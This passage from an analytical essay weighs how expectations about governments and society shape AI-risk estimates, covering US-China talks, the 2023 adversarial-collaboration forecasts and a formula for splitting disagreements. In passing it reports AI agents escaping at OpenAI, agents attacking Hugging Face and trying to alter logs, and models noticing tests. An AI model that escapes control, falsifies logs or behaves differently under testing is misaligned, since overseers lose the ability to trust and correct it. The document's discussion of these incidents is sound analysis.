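American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. On 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

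The two leaders nevertheless agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

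Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026). The next day Trump said superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

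Trump changed his position in eight weeks, which someone who believed in Yudkowsky's law of continued failure wouldn't have expected. But one remark is limited evidence, and nine days later CBS News was still describing him as opposed to any guardrails because he wanted to win the race with China.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must take part in any major military decision involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how compliance with the new agreement would be checked, and that they have not decided which operations count as major.

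This promise was relatively easy to make because it does not restrict the race. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and he argued that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Tan calls that belief the saviour premium. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed these curbs among the things that could undo the goodwill.

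The alert channel could matter more than the friendly statements. A government that learns promptly of a rival's accident has less reason to assume the worst, which in Tan's model makes mutual restraint easier. But governments can share only what they know, and in July even OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' work.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how both countries develop, test and use the most advanced models.

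### How much the public cares

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a University of Chicago research organisation, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The public is more attentive than it is in the stories Barnett criticised and, contrary to what the character Alice expected, hasn't simply got used to AI.

A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without caring enough to change their vote, so the 64% figure doesn't measure salience in Schubert's sense. Pollsters could measure it better by asking people to rank AI against prices, jobs and health care, or by asking what they would give up for slower AI progress.

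The November elections are some evidence of how the public may respond to AI. Voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ. But much of the criticism is about noise and pollution, so a politician could satisfy many critics by moving the data centres, without making any AI model safer.

Campaigners are trying to turn general unease about AI into a single demand. The Associated Press reported that a new group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI companies, said she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. If she is right, public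 attention is slowly leading to rules, as Barnett predicted, though campaigners are helping more than he thought necessary.

### What each side can claim

Ben and Anna could both find support in most of these events.

| Event | Ben's reading | Anna's reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training twice | A company stopped when its systems misbehaved | Both pauses ended within weeks, and outsiders hadn't verified the repairs |
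| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It gave up a planned release for safety | One model at one company |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | It still paused some training in August | Competition defeated a promise to stop |
| Six companies sign the accord | They accepted outside auditors | Nobody can enforce it |
| The US and China hold talks | Rivals agreed to warn each other of incidents | No published terms, and new chip curbs the same week |
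| The EU enforces its rules on general-purpose models | Binding rules cover the most capable models | They took more than five years, and the EU delayed other duties |
| Congress passes no law | Several bills are under discussion | Three years of alarm produced no statute |

An event favours one view over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that view. Suppose someone starts out thinking Ben and Anna equally likely to be right, and judges that a company holding back a model this year was 90% likely on Ben's view and 60% likely on Anna's. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra should then raise their confidence in Ben's view from 50% to 60%. If they also judge that the lack of any federal law by now was 40% likely on Ben's view and 85% likely on Anna's, their confidence in Ben's view should fall to about 41%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a careful observer's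 confidence can change little over several years of dramatic news.

Pessimists about society's response to AI have been more accurate about some kinds of response than others. Those who expected people to forget each incident were mostly wrong. Companies have also given up more than a simple model of a race between them would predict, though usually for a short time. Pessimists were most accurate about binding U.S. federal rules, where the one substantial measure from 2023 is no longer in force and nothing of similar strength has replaced it.

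MIRI, by contrast, expected that ordinary responses would not be enough, and the second escape at OpenAI fits that prediction well. The company had strong reasons to prevent a repeat and had just published a detailed plan to do so, but it failed within a month. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests before release less reliable. However, the September incident was much smaller than the July one, and OpenAI contained it. People could still switch off the systems in both incidents, so neither is much evidence about the far more capable systems on which MIRI's argument depends.

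### Barnett's forecast so far

Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules on deception before 2035. As of December 2026, it hasn't adopted them, and a little over eight of the forecast's eleven years are left.

Three years have passed without such rules, which is a mild reason to lower Barnett's estimate. Someone who started at 75%, the middle of his range, and thought the rules were equally likely to arrive in any year should now be at about 63%. The same calculation turns his whole range into roughly 48–81%. The drop should probably be smaller, because Barnett expected pressure for rules to grow as AI became more capable, and so thought they were more likely to come in later years.

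Within the United States, California has come nearest to what Barnett forecast, which was a requirement that companies look for deception by their models. Its law, SB 53, requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would qualify. More importantly for the forecast, SB 53 makes companies report deception they find but doesn't make them look for it. European rules come closer to requiring that, because they oblige companies to test the most capable models for serious risks, but Barnett's forecast was about the United States.

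Continuous independent evaluation would do more than any other proposal before Congress to fulfil his forecast, provided that evaluators had to check for deception as well as dangerous skills. Legislators who want to write that requirement into a bill can now cite a case in which agents tried to alter the logs that people would have used to find out what the agents had done.

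## How much of the disagreement comes from expectations about society

Anna and Ben agree about the technology, so the whole gap between their 35% and 5% comes from what they expect of other people. Real disputes about AI risk are harder to separate into parts, because people who disagree about governments usually disagree about AI too. The most direct evidence on how much each disagreement matters comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published a report in 2024. An article followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

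### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute recruited two groups of 11 people. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began looking for this second group by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the project.

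For eight weeks the groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

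The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

The forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out, before Biden's executive order, the British summit and several years of rapid AI progress. They are good evidence of what people disagreed about then, but many participants would probably give different numbers now.

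### What each group expected of people

The Forecasting Research Institute names four long-term questions that drove the disagreement:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than people in all relevant fields;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how adequately society will respond to the dangers.

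Rosenberg and colleagues devote most of their analysis of long-term expectations to timelines and dangerous goals. Readers have to piece together participants' views on society's response from scattered comments and a few forecasts.

The sceptics expected people to defend themselves. One of them, Blake (all the names are aliases), said the main disagreement was about how humanity would react to AI, and thought people had a much stronger "collective sense of self preservation" than the other side assumed. Hank expected people to shut AI down if it behaved worse and worse. James thought experts underrated safeguards that are very good but imperfect. Several sceptics, like Narayanan and Kapoor, also expected companies and consumers to adopt AI slowly.

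Concerned participants talked more about incentives. Teshi called the leading AI companies reckless and said they neglected simple precautions. Zoe thought countries would find it harder to cooperate once they saw AI as a strategic advantage, as in Tan's model. But none of the concerned participants named policy as their main disagreement with the sceptics. If their high estimates had rested mostly on a low opinion of governments, some would probably have said so. They sound more like Bensinger, who makes strong claims about AI and only weak ones about society.

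Teshi also noticed that the groups set up the problem differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items with even odds, the sceptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other method gives 97%. Both methods can include society's response. A sceptic can see every step towards disaster as another chance for people to intervene, while a concerned participant sees a competent response as one more thing that has to go right.

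In the long-term forecasts, both groups thought that "powerful AI" would very probably exist by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop it by then but not deploy it widely, whether because of a coordinated decision, the cost or some other reason, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Even if deliberate restraint accounted for all of the sceptics' 20.4%, it would prevent wide deployment in less than a quarter of the futures in which powerful AI exists. Restraint of this kind therefore explains very little of the 160-fold difference between the groups.

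The other forecast was for a disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, less than twice their figure for an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics' two figures differ so much because sceptics may expect survivors to respond well, or may think it hard to kill people in remote places. The groups were still 31 points apart on the 60% question, so most of their disagreement is about whether such a disaster will happen, not whether humanity would recover from it.

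### Three people who changed their minds

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public attention made coordination or a slowdown more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A participant who went from 21% to 18% had thought harder about regulation and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

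That admission is a small, real example of confusing a baseline estimate with an all-things-considered one. The question was about what would actually happen, but a specialist in AI risk had answered it largely without considering what governments would do. Accounting for governments lowered the estimate by a seventh.

The concerned group's 11 estimates fell by a total of about 51 percentage points, and these three people accounted for 38 of those points. Thinking about society's response therefore closed about an eighth of the gap between the two groups' averages in two months. But 30 of the 38 points came from one person, who gave the public mood as only part of the reason.

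Some of the optimism has not held up. The participant who came down to 18% thought it somewhat likely that both the EU and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. By the end of 2026, the EU had binding rules for the most capable models, but the United States had revoked its order and passed no law.

### What an answer would be worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. They spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these and about an hour each on four. For every question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their risk estimate if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's risk estimate must be if it didn't.

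They ranked the questions by value of information, which is the average change in someone's estimate from learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In their example, Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. She will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, so her estimate will move up or down by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

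A question has little value for Alice if she is already nearly sure of the answer, or if neither answer would change her estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues measure these changes on a logarithmic scale, where a change of one percentage point counts for more when the risk is close to zero. On that scale, Alice's question is worth about 2% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Even the questions the concerned group found most useful were worth only about the same.

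Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much closer a sceptic and a concerned participant would move after learning the answer to each question. The question that would bring them closest was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A typical pair began 22.7 points apart and could expect to be about 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, a reduction of about 5%. Most of the narrowing would happen if evaluators didn't find these abilities, because concerned participants would then become slightly less worried. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this question, but an evaluator would have to find all three abilities for the answer to be yes.

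### The policy questions

If expectations about society accounted for much of the disagreement, questions about laws, treaties and warning shots should explain at least as much of it as other questions do. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
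| The US adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| The US and China join a body that checks AI safety standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| One AI disaster | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
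| Two AI disasters, the second worse (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters, the second worse (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

To count, the single disaster had to cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. In the escalating pair, the first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second had to be ten times as bad and happen within three years. Every figure is a median, so the numbers in the same row can come from different people.

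Most of these answers are the opposite of what Anna and Ben's example would suggest. More worried people generally expected more government action, and the difference over compulsory testing was very large. The package of 12 policies from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy is an exception, but only in the one-hour forecast. In a ten-minute version that required four of the policies instead of five, the concerned group gave a probability of 65% and the sceptics 15%.

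The sceptics' low estimates therefore can't come from expecting a wave of early regulation. More likely, they expected little danger by 2030 and thought people would respond to danger when it appeared. Hank can be sure that people would shut down a misbehaving AI and still doubt that Congress will pass a testing law this decade. Congress hasn't passed one so far, so the sceptics' forecast has been the more accurate one to date.

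The concerned group expected little help from compulsory tests or an enforced pause, but for different reasons. They thought the tests were likely, but put the risk at 21% with or without them. They thought the risk would be almost 60% lower if a pause were enforced, but gave that only a 5% chance. Neither question was worth much to them, because they expected the answer to change their estimate of the risk little or not at all.

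The testing question had zero value of information for the median person in each group. For the median concerned participant, learning the answer to the pause question was worth about 0.3% as much as knowing the outcome for certain, compared with 0.4% for the policy package question and 0.7% for the international body question. The figure was higher, at 2.4%, for learning whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Shah and Christiano, would say that their own estimates had halved.

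The policy questions would do even less to reduce the disagreement. For a typical pair of opponents, the one-hour question on the policy package would narrow the gap by about 0.05%. The pause question would widen it by about 1.5%, and the question on the international body would widen it by almost 1%. Both groups thought a pause was unlikely. If it didn't happen, most sceptics would not change their views, and concerned participants would become slightly more worried.

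The questions on escalating disasters produced the strangest result. When concerned participants had ten minutes, their median estimate of the risk after two such disasters was 37%, one of the highest figures they gave for any event. When they had an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

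Either direction makes sense, because two disasters would show that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled but might also frighten governments into acting, as Schubert and Barnett expect warning shots to do. An hour may have given people time to think about the reaction as well as the damage, but that is only a guess, and in a group of 11 a few changed answers can move the median a long way. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a reason to doubt that such forecasts are robust.

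The sceptics, by contrast, became more worried in both versions. In the longer one, their median rose from 0.10% to 1.30%. They had argued that AI was unlikely to do serious harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. A second, worse disaster would mean they had been wrong about both. Their low estimates therefore seem to depend partly on trust in society, but only a catastrophe would reduce that trust, and hardly any of them expected one.

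### Why these questions explain so little

Participants' comments suggest that society's response matters to the dispute, yet answers to questions about policy would barely reduce it. The questions' 2030 deadline is an obvious possible explanation, since most of the century comes later, but it fits the sceptics better than the concerned group. The median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, so the years to 2030 were less than 2% of the time until then. The concerned group's median was 2045, which makes those years about a third of the time. The METR question also had a 2030 deadline, and its answer would reduce the disagreement much more.

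A later deadline might not have brought the groups together either. One of the four longer forecasts asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was more informative to the concerned group than any question with a 2030 deadline, but it would have widened the gap between a typical pair by about 5%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, and eight thought it would mean a lower one.

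The sceptics also started with estimates so low that they couldn't expect them to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. But this doesn't explain why the concerned group, whose estimates could change much more, found the policy questions so uninformative.

The wording of the questions explains more, because they asked whether governments would adopt policies but not how well the policies would work. A law that requires testing could mean anything from Barnett's searches for hidden motives to a form that companies fill in. Governments may also act because AI has become alarming, so a new law can be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. That could be why the concerned group gave 21% with or without compulsory tests, though they may also have thought the tests useless. A differently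 worded question would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

Expectations about society also affected the answers to questions that seem to be about technology. James, a sceptic, thought that if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, people would probably work harder on safeguards. Riley, a concerned participant, thought the same finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but also mean that powerful AI was closer, and wasn't sure of the net effect. The best question in the study therefore measured people's expectations about both AI and society's response, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

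Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three lowered theirs within weeks because policymakers and the public were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent, but people may learn more from a general change of mood than from any single law. Participants also judged each event in the table separately. Nobody asked how they would react if several happened together, such as the package of American policies, the international body and the pause. Such a combination is closer to what most people mean by society responding.

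Some pairs also differed from the typical one. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of the METR question was the best way to narrow the gap. For eight, it was a question about policy, and for another 15 it was one about AI disasters. So society's response may be central to some people's disagreements even though it is marginal to most. These counts are rough because there were only 22 participants and many answers took ten minutes.

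The deadline and the wording probably make society's response look less important than it is. Still, differing expectations about it seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between these groups. If the groups had agreed about everything else, the sceptics would have had to expect a response that removed more than 99% of the risk.

However, the organisers chose people whose estimates were very far apart. Ord's allowance for society's response only halves his estimate, which could explain the whole disagreement between someone at 20% and someone at 10%, but very little of the disagreement between someone at 20% and someone at 0.12%. Expectations about society may matter most among people who are all fairly worried, a group this study wasn't designed to examine.

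### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series of interviews with scientists, company heads and other public figures. The study was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026.

Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and settled the result. Each premise went into one of five categories: a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

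The researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The researchers then looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
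|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests spent much of their time discussing present facts, but these were seldom the root of their disagreements. Two thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found little sign of a moral conflict.

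These categories don't show how much of the disagreement concerns society. The forecasts could include both "governments will regulate AI" and "AI will improve itself", and the causal claims could include both "inspections prevent accidents" and "training produces hidden goals". The two thirds could be mostly about society, mostly about AI or evenly split.

One pair of guests shows what the categories can contain. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects each new danger to prompt a countermeasure, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three roots:

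- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace;
- whether a large number of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable;
- whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to disasters that allow no second chance.

All three are about how fast capabilities advance or how well mitigations work, not whether people will try to protect themselves. Yampolskiy can agree with LeCun that people will try and still expect them to fail, which makes his view closer to MIRI's than to Anna's.

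The wider catalogue also includes arguments about society's response. The most common pessimistic argument, which appeared in 14 chains of reasoning, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. The claim that technology outpaces human oversight appeared in 11. Leading optimistic arguments were mostly about AI itself, for example that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that systems people design won't have the drives that evolution gave animals.

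These counts depend on whom Fridman invited and what he asked them. His guests talk a lot about science and technology, so they may say less about legislatures than diplomats would. Most of the paired guests also never debated each other, and might have dropped some objections if they had. But the premises are already extracted, so researchers could answer the question more directly by re-sorting the root disagreements according to whether each is about AI systems or about the people responding to them.

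## How to separate the assumptions

We can't tell from Anna's 35% why she expects so little of society. She may think it has only a 25% chance of acting, but that acting would halve the risk. Or she may be certain that it will act but, like someone at MIRI, think this would remove only an eighth of the risk. In the first case her main worry is politics, and in the second it is whether the remedies work.

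The parts fit together in a short formula:

R = r(1 − a·e)

R is the all-things-considered estimate and r is the baseline estimate. a is the probability that society takes substantial mitigating steps in time, and e is the effectiveness of those steps, meaning the share of the baseline risk they would remove. Effectiveness is negative if the steps increase the risk, as a test might if deceptive models can pass it.

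Suppose two more forecasters, Dora and Emil, both have a baseline of 40%. Dora gives society a 90% chance of acting and thinks its steps would remove 90% of the risk, so her estimate is 40% × (1 − 0.81), or 7.6%. Emil gives society a 30% chance of acting and thinks its steps would remove half the risk, so his estimate is 40% × (1 − 0.15), or 34%. Their estimates are 26.4 percentage points apart.

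### Swapping one assumption at a time

To see where the gap comes from, Emil can borrow Dora's assumptions one by one. The table gives the estimate for each combination.

| | Steps remove 50% (Emil) | Steps remove 90% (Dora) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of action (Emil) | 34% | 29.2% |
| 90% chance of action (Dora) | 22% | 7.6% |

If Emil first adopts Dora's probability of action, his estimate falls by 12 points, from 34% to 22%. Adopting her view of effectiveness then lowers it by another 14.4 points. If he adopts them in the opposite order, effectiveness accounts for only 4.8 points and the probability of action for 21.6. The order matters because a more effective remedy reduces the risk only a little if people probably won't use it.

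A fair way to divide the gap is to average the results from the two orders, since neither order is more correct. This gives 16.8 points to the probability of action and 9.6 to effectiveness. The average is an example of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation among the people who produced them. It works for any number of assumptions, but the number of orders grows quickly, to six for three assumptions and 24 for four.

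The averages show how much each disagreement matters, but not what to work on. If Emil is right about the present, a campaign that raised the chance of action to 90% would cut the risk by 12 points, while research that raised effectiveness to 90% would cut it by only 4.8. If society is already 90% likely to act, the same research would cut the risk by 14.4 points. Barnett's advice to campaign less and help make the rules better follows this reasoning, and it depends on his being right that rules are coming.

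When two people have different baselines, their estimates are easier to compare as a ratio. Suppose Emil argues with someone who shares Dora's view of society but has a baseline of 10%, and therefore an estimate of 1.9%. Emil's estimate is about 18 times as high, because his baseline is four times as high and the share of the risk he expects to remain is about 4.5 times as high (85% against 19%). These two factors are similar in size and give the same product in either order, so the two disagreements matter about equally.

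### Where the formula can mislead

The definition of "substantial" steps affects both a and e. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a modest law that removes a fifth of the risk, a 20% chance of a strict treaty that removes nine tenths, and a 30% chance of nothing. With a baseline risk of 40%, her estimate is 28.8%. If she counts both the law and the treaty as substantial, she gives society a 70% chance of acting, with an average effectiveness of 40%. If she counts only the treaty, the figures are 20% and 90%, and her estimate rises to 32.8% unless she accounts for the law elsewhere. Two people can therefore disagree about whether society will act only because they define "substantial" differently.

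The formula also assumes that society is equally likely to act whether the danger is large or small. Suppose there is an even chance that AI safety is hard, with a baseline of 70%, or easy, with a baseline of 10%, so the average baseline is 40%. If society has a 60% chance of acting and its steps halve the risk, the formula gives 28%. But society may be more likely to act if the danger is large and obvious. With a 90% chance of action in the hard case and 30% in the easy one, the risk is 23.5%. If AI hides the danger in the hard case and the chances are reversed, the risk is 32.5%. The average chance of action is 60% each time, so a forecaster should also say under what conditions society would act.

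A single figure for effectiveness can also hide differences between kinds of catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and careless deployment under competition. They warn that multiplying the same factors together for all four would obscure their different causes and the different safeguards they can need. A perfect alignment method, for example, may do nothing about misuse. Using the formula separately for each kind of catastrophe avoids this problem.

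### Adding the pace of capabilities

Suppose two other forecasters, Farid and Grace, disagree only about how likely fast progress is. Both think that if capabilities rise fast, society will respond as Emil expects and the risk will be 34%, and that if capabilities rise slowly, society will respond as Dora expects and the risk will be 7.6%. Farid gives fast progress a 10% chance, so his overall risk estimate is 10.2%. Grace gives it an 80% chance, so hers is 28.7%.

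If someone asks them only about society, the real disagreement is almost impossible to see:

| | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast progress | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that society acts | 84% | 42% |
| Effectiveness if it acts | 89% | 67% |
| All-things-considered estimate | 10.2% | 28.7% |

Farid seems to trust governments and Grace seems not to. Discussing the ozone treaty and the financial crisis wouldn't explain their disagreement, because they would draw the same lessons from both. They would find out what they disagree about only if each gave one estimate for fast progress and another for slow progress. Real forecasters may also have a higher baseline for fast progress, which the separate estimates would reveal.

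To separate the assumptions, people would have to agree on what "fast" means. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control, even if both grow slowly. But there is no agreed measure of either, and a widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with a wide margin. A workable question therefore compares two measurable things, such as how long METR's time horizon takes to double and how long a legislature takes to pass a law.

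### The swap on real forecasts

The same method works on the 2023 adversarial collaboration's question about the package of American AI policies. The concerned group's median estimates were a 36% chance that the policies would be adopted, an 18% risk if they were, and a 27.8% risk if they weren't. Together, these give an overall risk of about 24.3%. If the group used the sceptics' 50% chance of adoption and kept its own two risk estimates, the overall risk would fall by only about 1.4 points, to 22.9%.

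Almost all of the gap comes from the two groups' different estimates of the risk with and without the policies. If the concerned group kept its own 36% chance that the policies would pass but adopted the sceptics' risks, 0.10% with the policies and 0.14% without them, its overall estimate would fall to 0.13%. The disagreement about whether the policies would pass explains about 0.7 percentage points of the 24-point gap, or roughly 3%, averaged over the two orders in which the assumptions can be swapped.

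These figures are approximate because medians don't always combine. Suppose three people give these answers:

| | Chance of the law | Risk if it passes | Risk if not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Second person | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Third person | 90% | 30% | 10% | 28% |

The medians of the first three columns are 50%, 20% and 20%. Combining them gives an overall risk of 20%, but the median overall risk is 28%. An exact swap would use each participant's own answers.

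The probability of the event matters more for the question of whether METR would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and put the existential risk at 1% if it happened and 0.10% if not. If they instead used the concerned group's 25% chance, their overall risk estimate would triple, from 0.11% to 0.33%.

Rosenberg and colleagues made a similar swap to find out how much each group would expect the other to learn from an answer. The sceptics would learn very little from the METR question by their own probabilities, but about 120 times as much by the concerned group's. For the policy question, the swap didn't change how much the sceptics would learn, and it roughly doubled the small amount the concerned group would. So an argument about whether AI will soon have dangerous abilities could shift the sceptics' views, but an argument about whether Congress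 will act would hardly shift either group's.

### What a law would cause and what it would reveal

All 11 concerned participants said they would be less worried if the United States adopted the policies. Six of the 11 sceptics said the same, and the other five said it would make no difference. People can understand the question the participants answered in two ways, so the fall in the concerned group's median from 27.8% to 18% does not necessarily mean that the group thought the policies would remove about 35% of the risk.

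The organisers asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". On a causal reading, participants should estimate how the policies themselves would change the risk. On an evidential reading, they should also consider what else must have happened for the policies to pass. AI might have become frightening, which would suggest a higher risk even if the policies were good, or governments might have become more competent, which would suggest a lower risk even if these policies were useless.

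The two readings can point in opposite directions. Suppose AI is equally likely to look alarming or tame by 2030, and that regulation would cut the risk by a quarter in either case:

| | With regulation | Without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI looks alarming | 30% | 40% |
| AI looks tame | 7.5% | 10% |

Suppose also that the government has an 80% chance of regulating AI that looks alarming and a 20% chance of regulating AI that looks tame. Someone who learns only that the government has regulated AI should conclude that AI is probably alarming and put the risk at 25.5%. Someone who learns that it hasn't should put the risk at 16%. The risk is higher where there is regulation, just as fires attended by more fire engines tend to do more damage. Yet always regulating would lower the average risk to 18.75%, from 25% with no regulation.

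Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants used the evidential reading, so the researchers say little about whether participants thought a given policy would help. Answers about economic growth of more than 15% in a year show the problem. Vincent, in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% with such growth and about 14% without it, because he thought the growth would be a sign of very powerful AI. Stella, in the same group, put the risk at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. She had noticed that the question didn't count production by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would show that people could control powerful systems. Neither was saying that growth itself would cause or prevent a catastrophe.

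Whoever writes the question can avoid the ambiguity by describing how the event comes about. For the policy question, the two versions might be:

- Causal: "Suppose a coin toss decides whether the United States adopts these policies in 2030, and the result is that it does. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100?"
- Evidential: "Suppose all you know about 2030 is that the United States has adopted these policies. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100?"

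The coin works because its result carries no information about how alarming AI is. To measure effectiveness, a researcher would ask the causal question again with the opposite result and compare the answers. A legislator deciding how to vote also needs the causal version. The evidential version suits someone who reads that a law has passed and wants to know how worried to be.

### Forecasts that change the response

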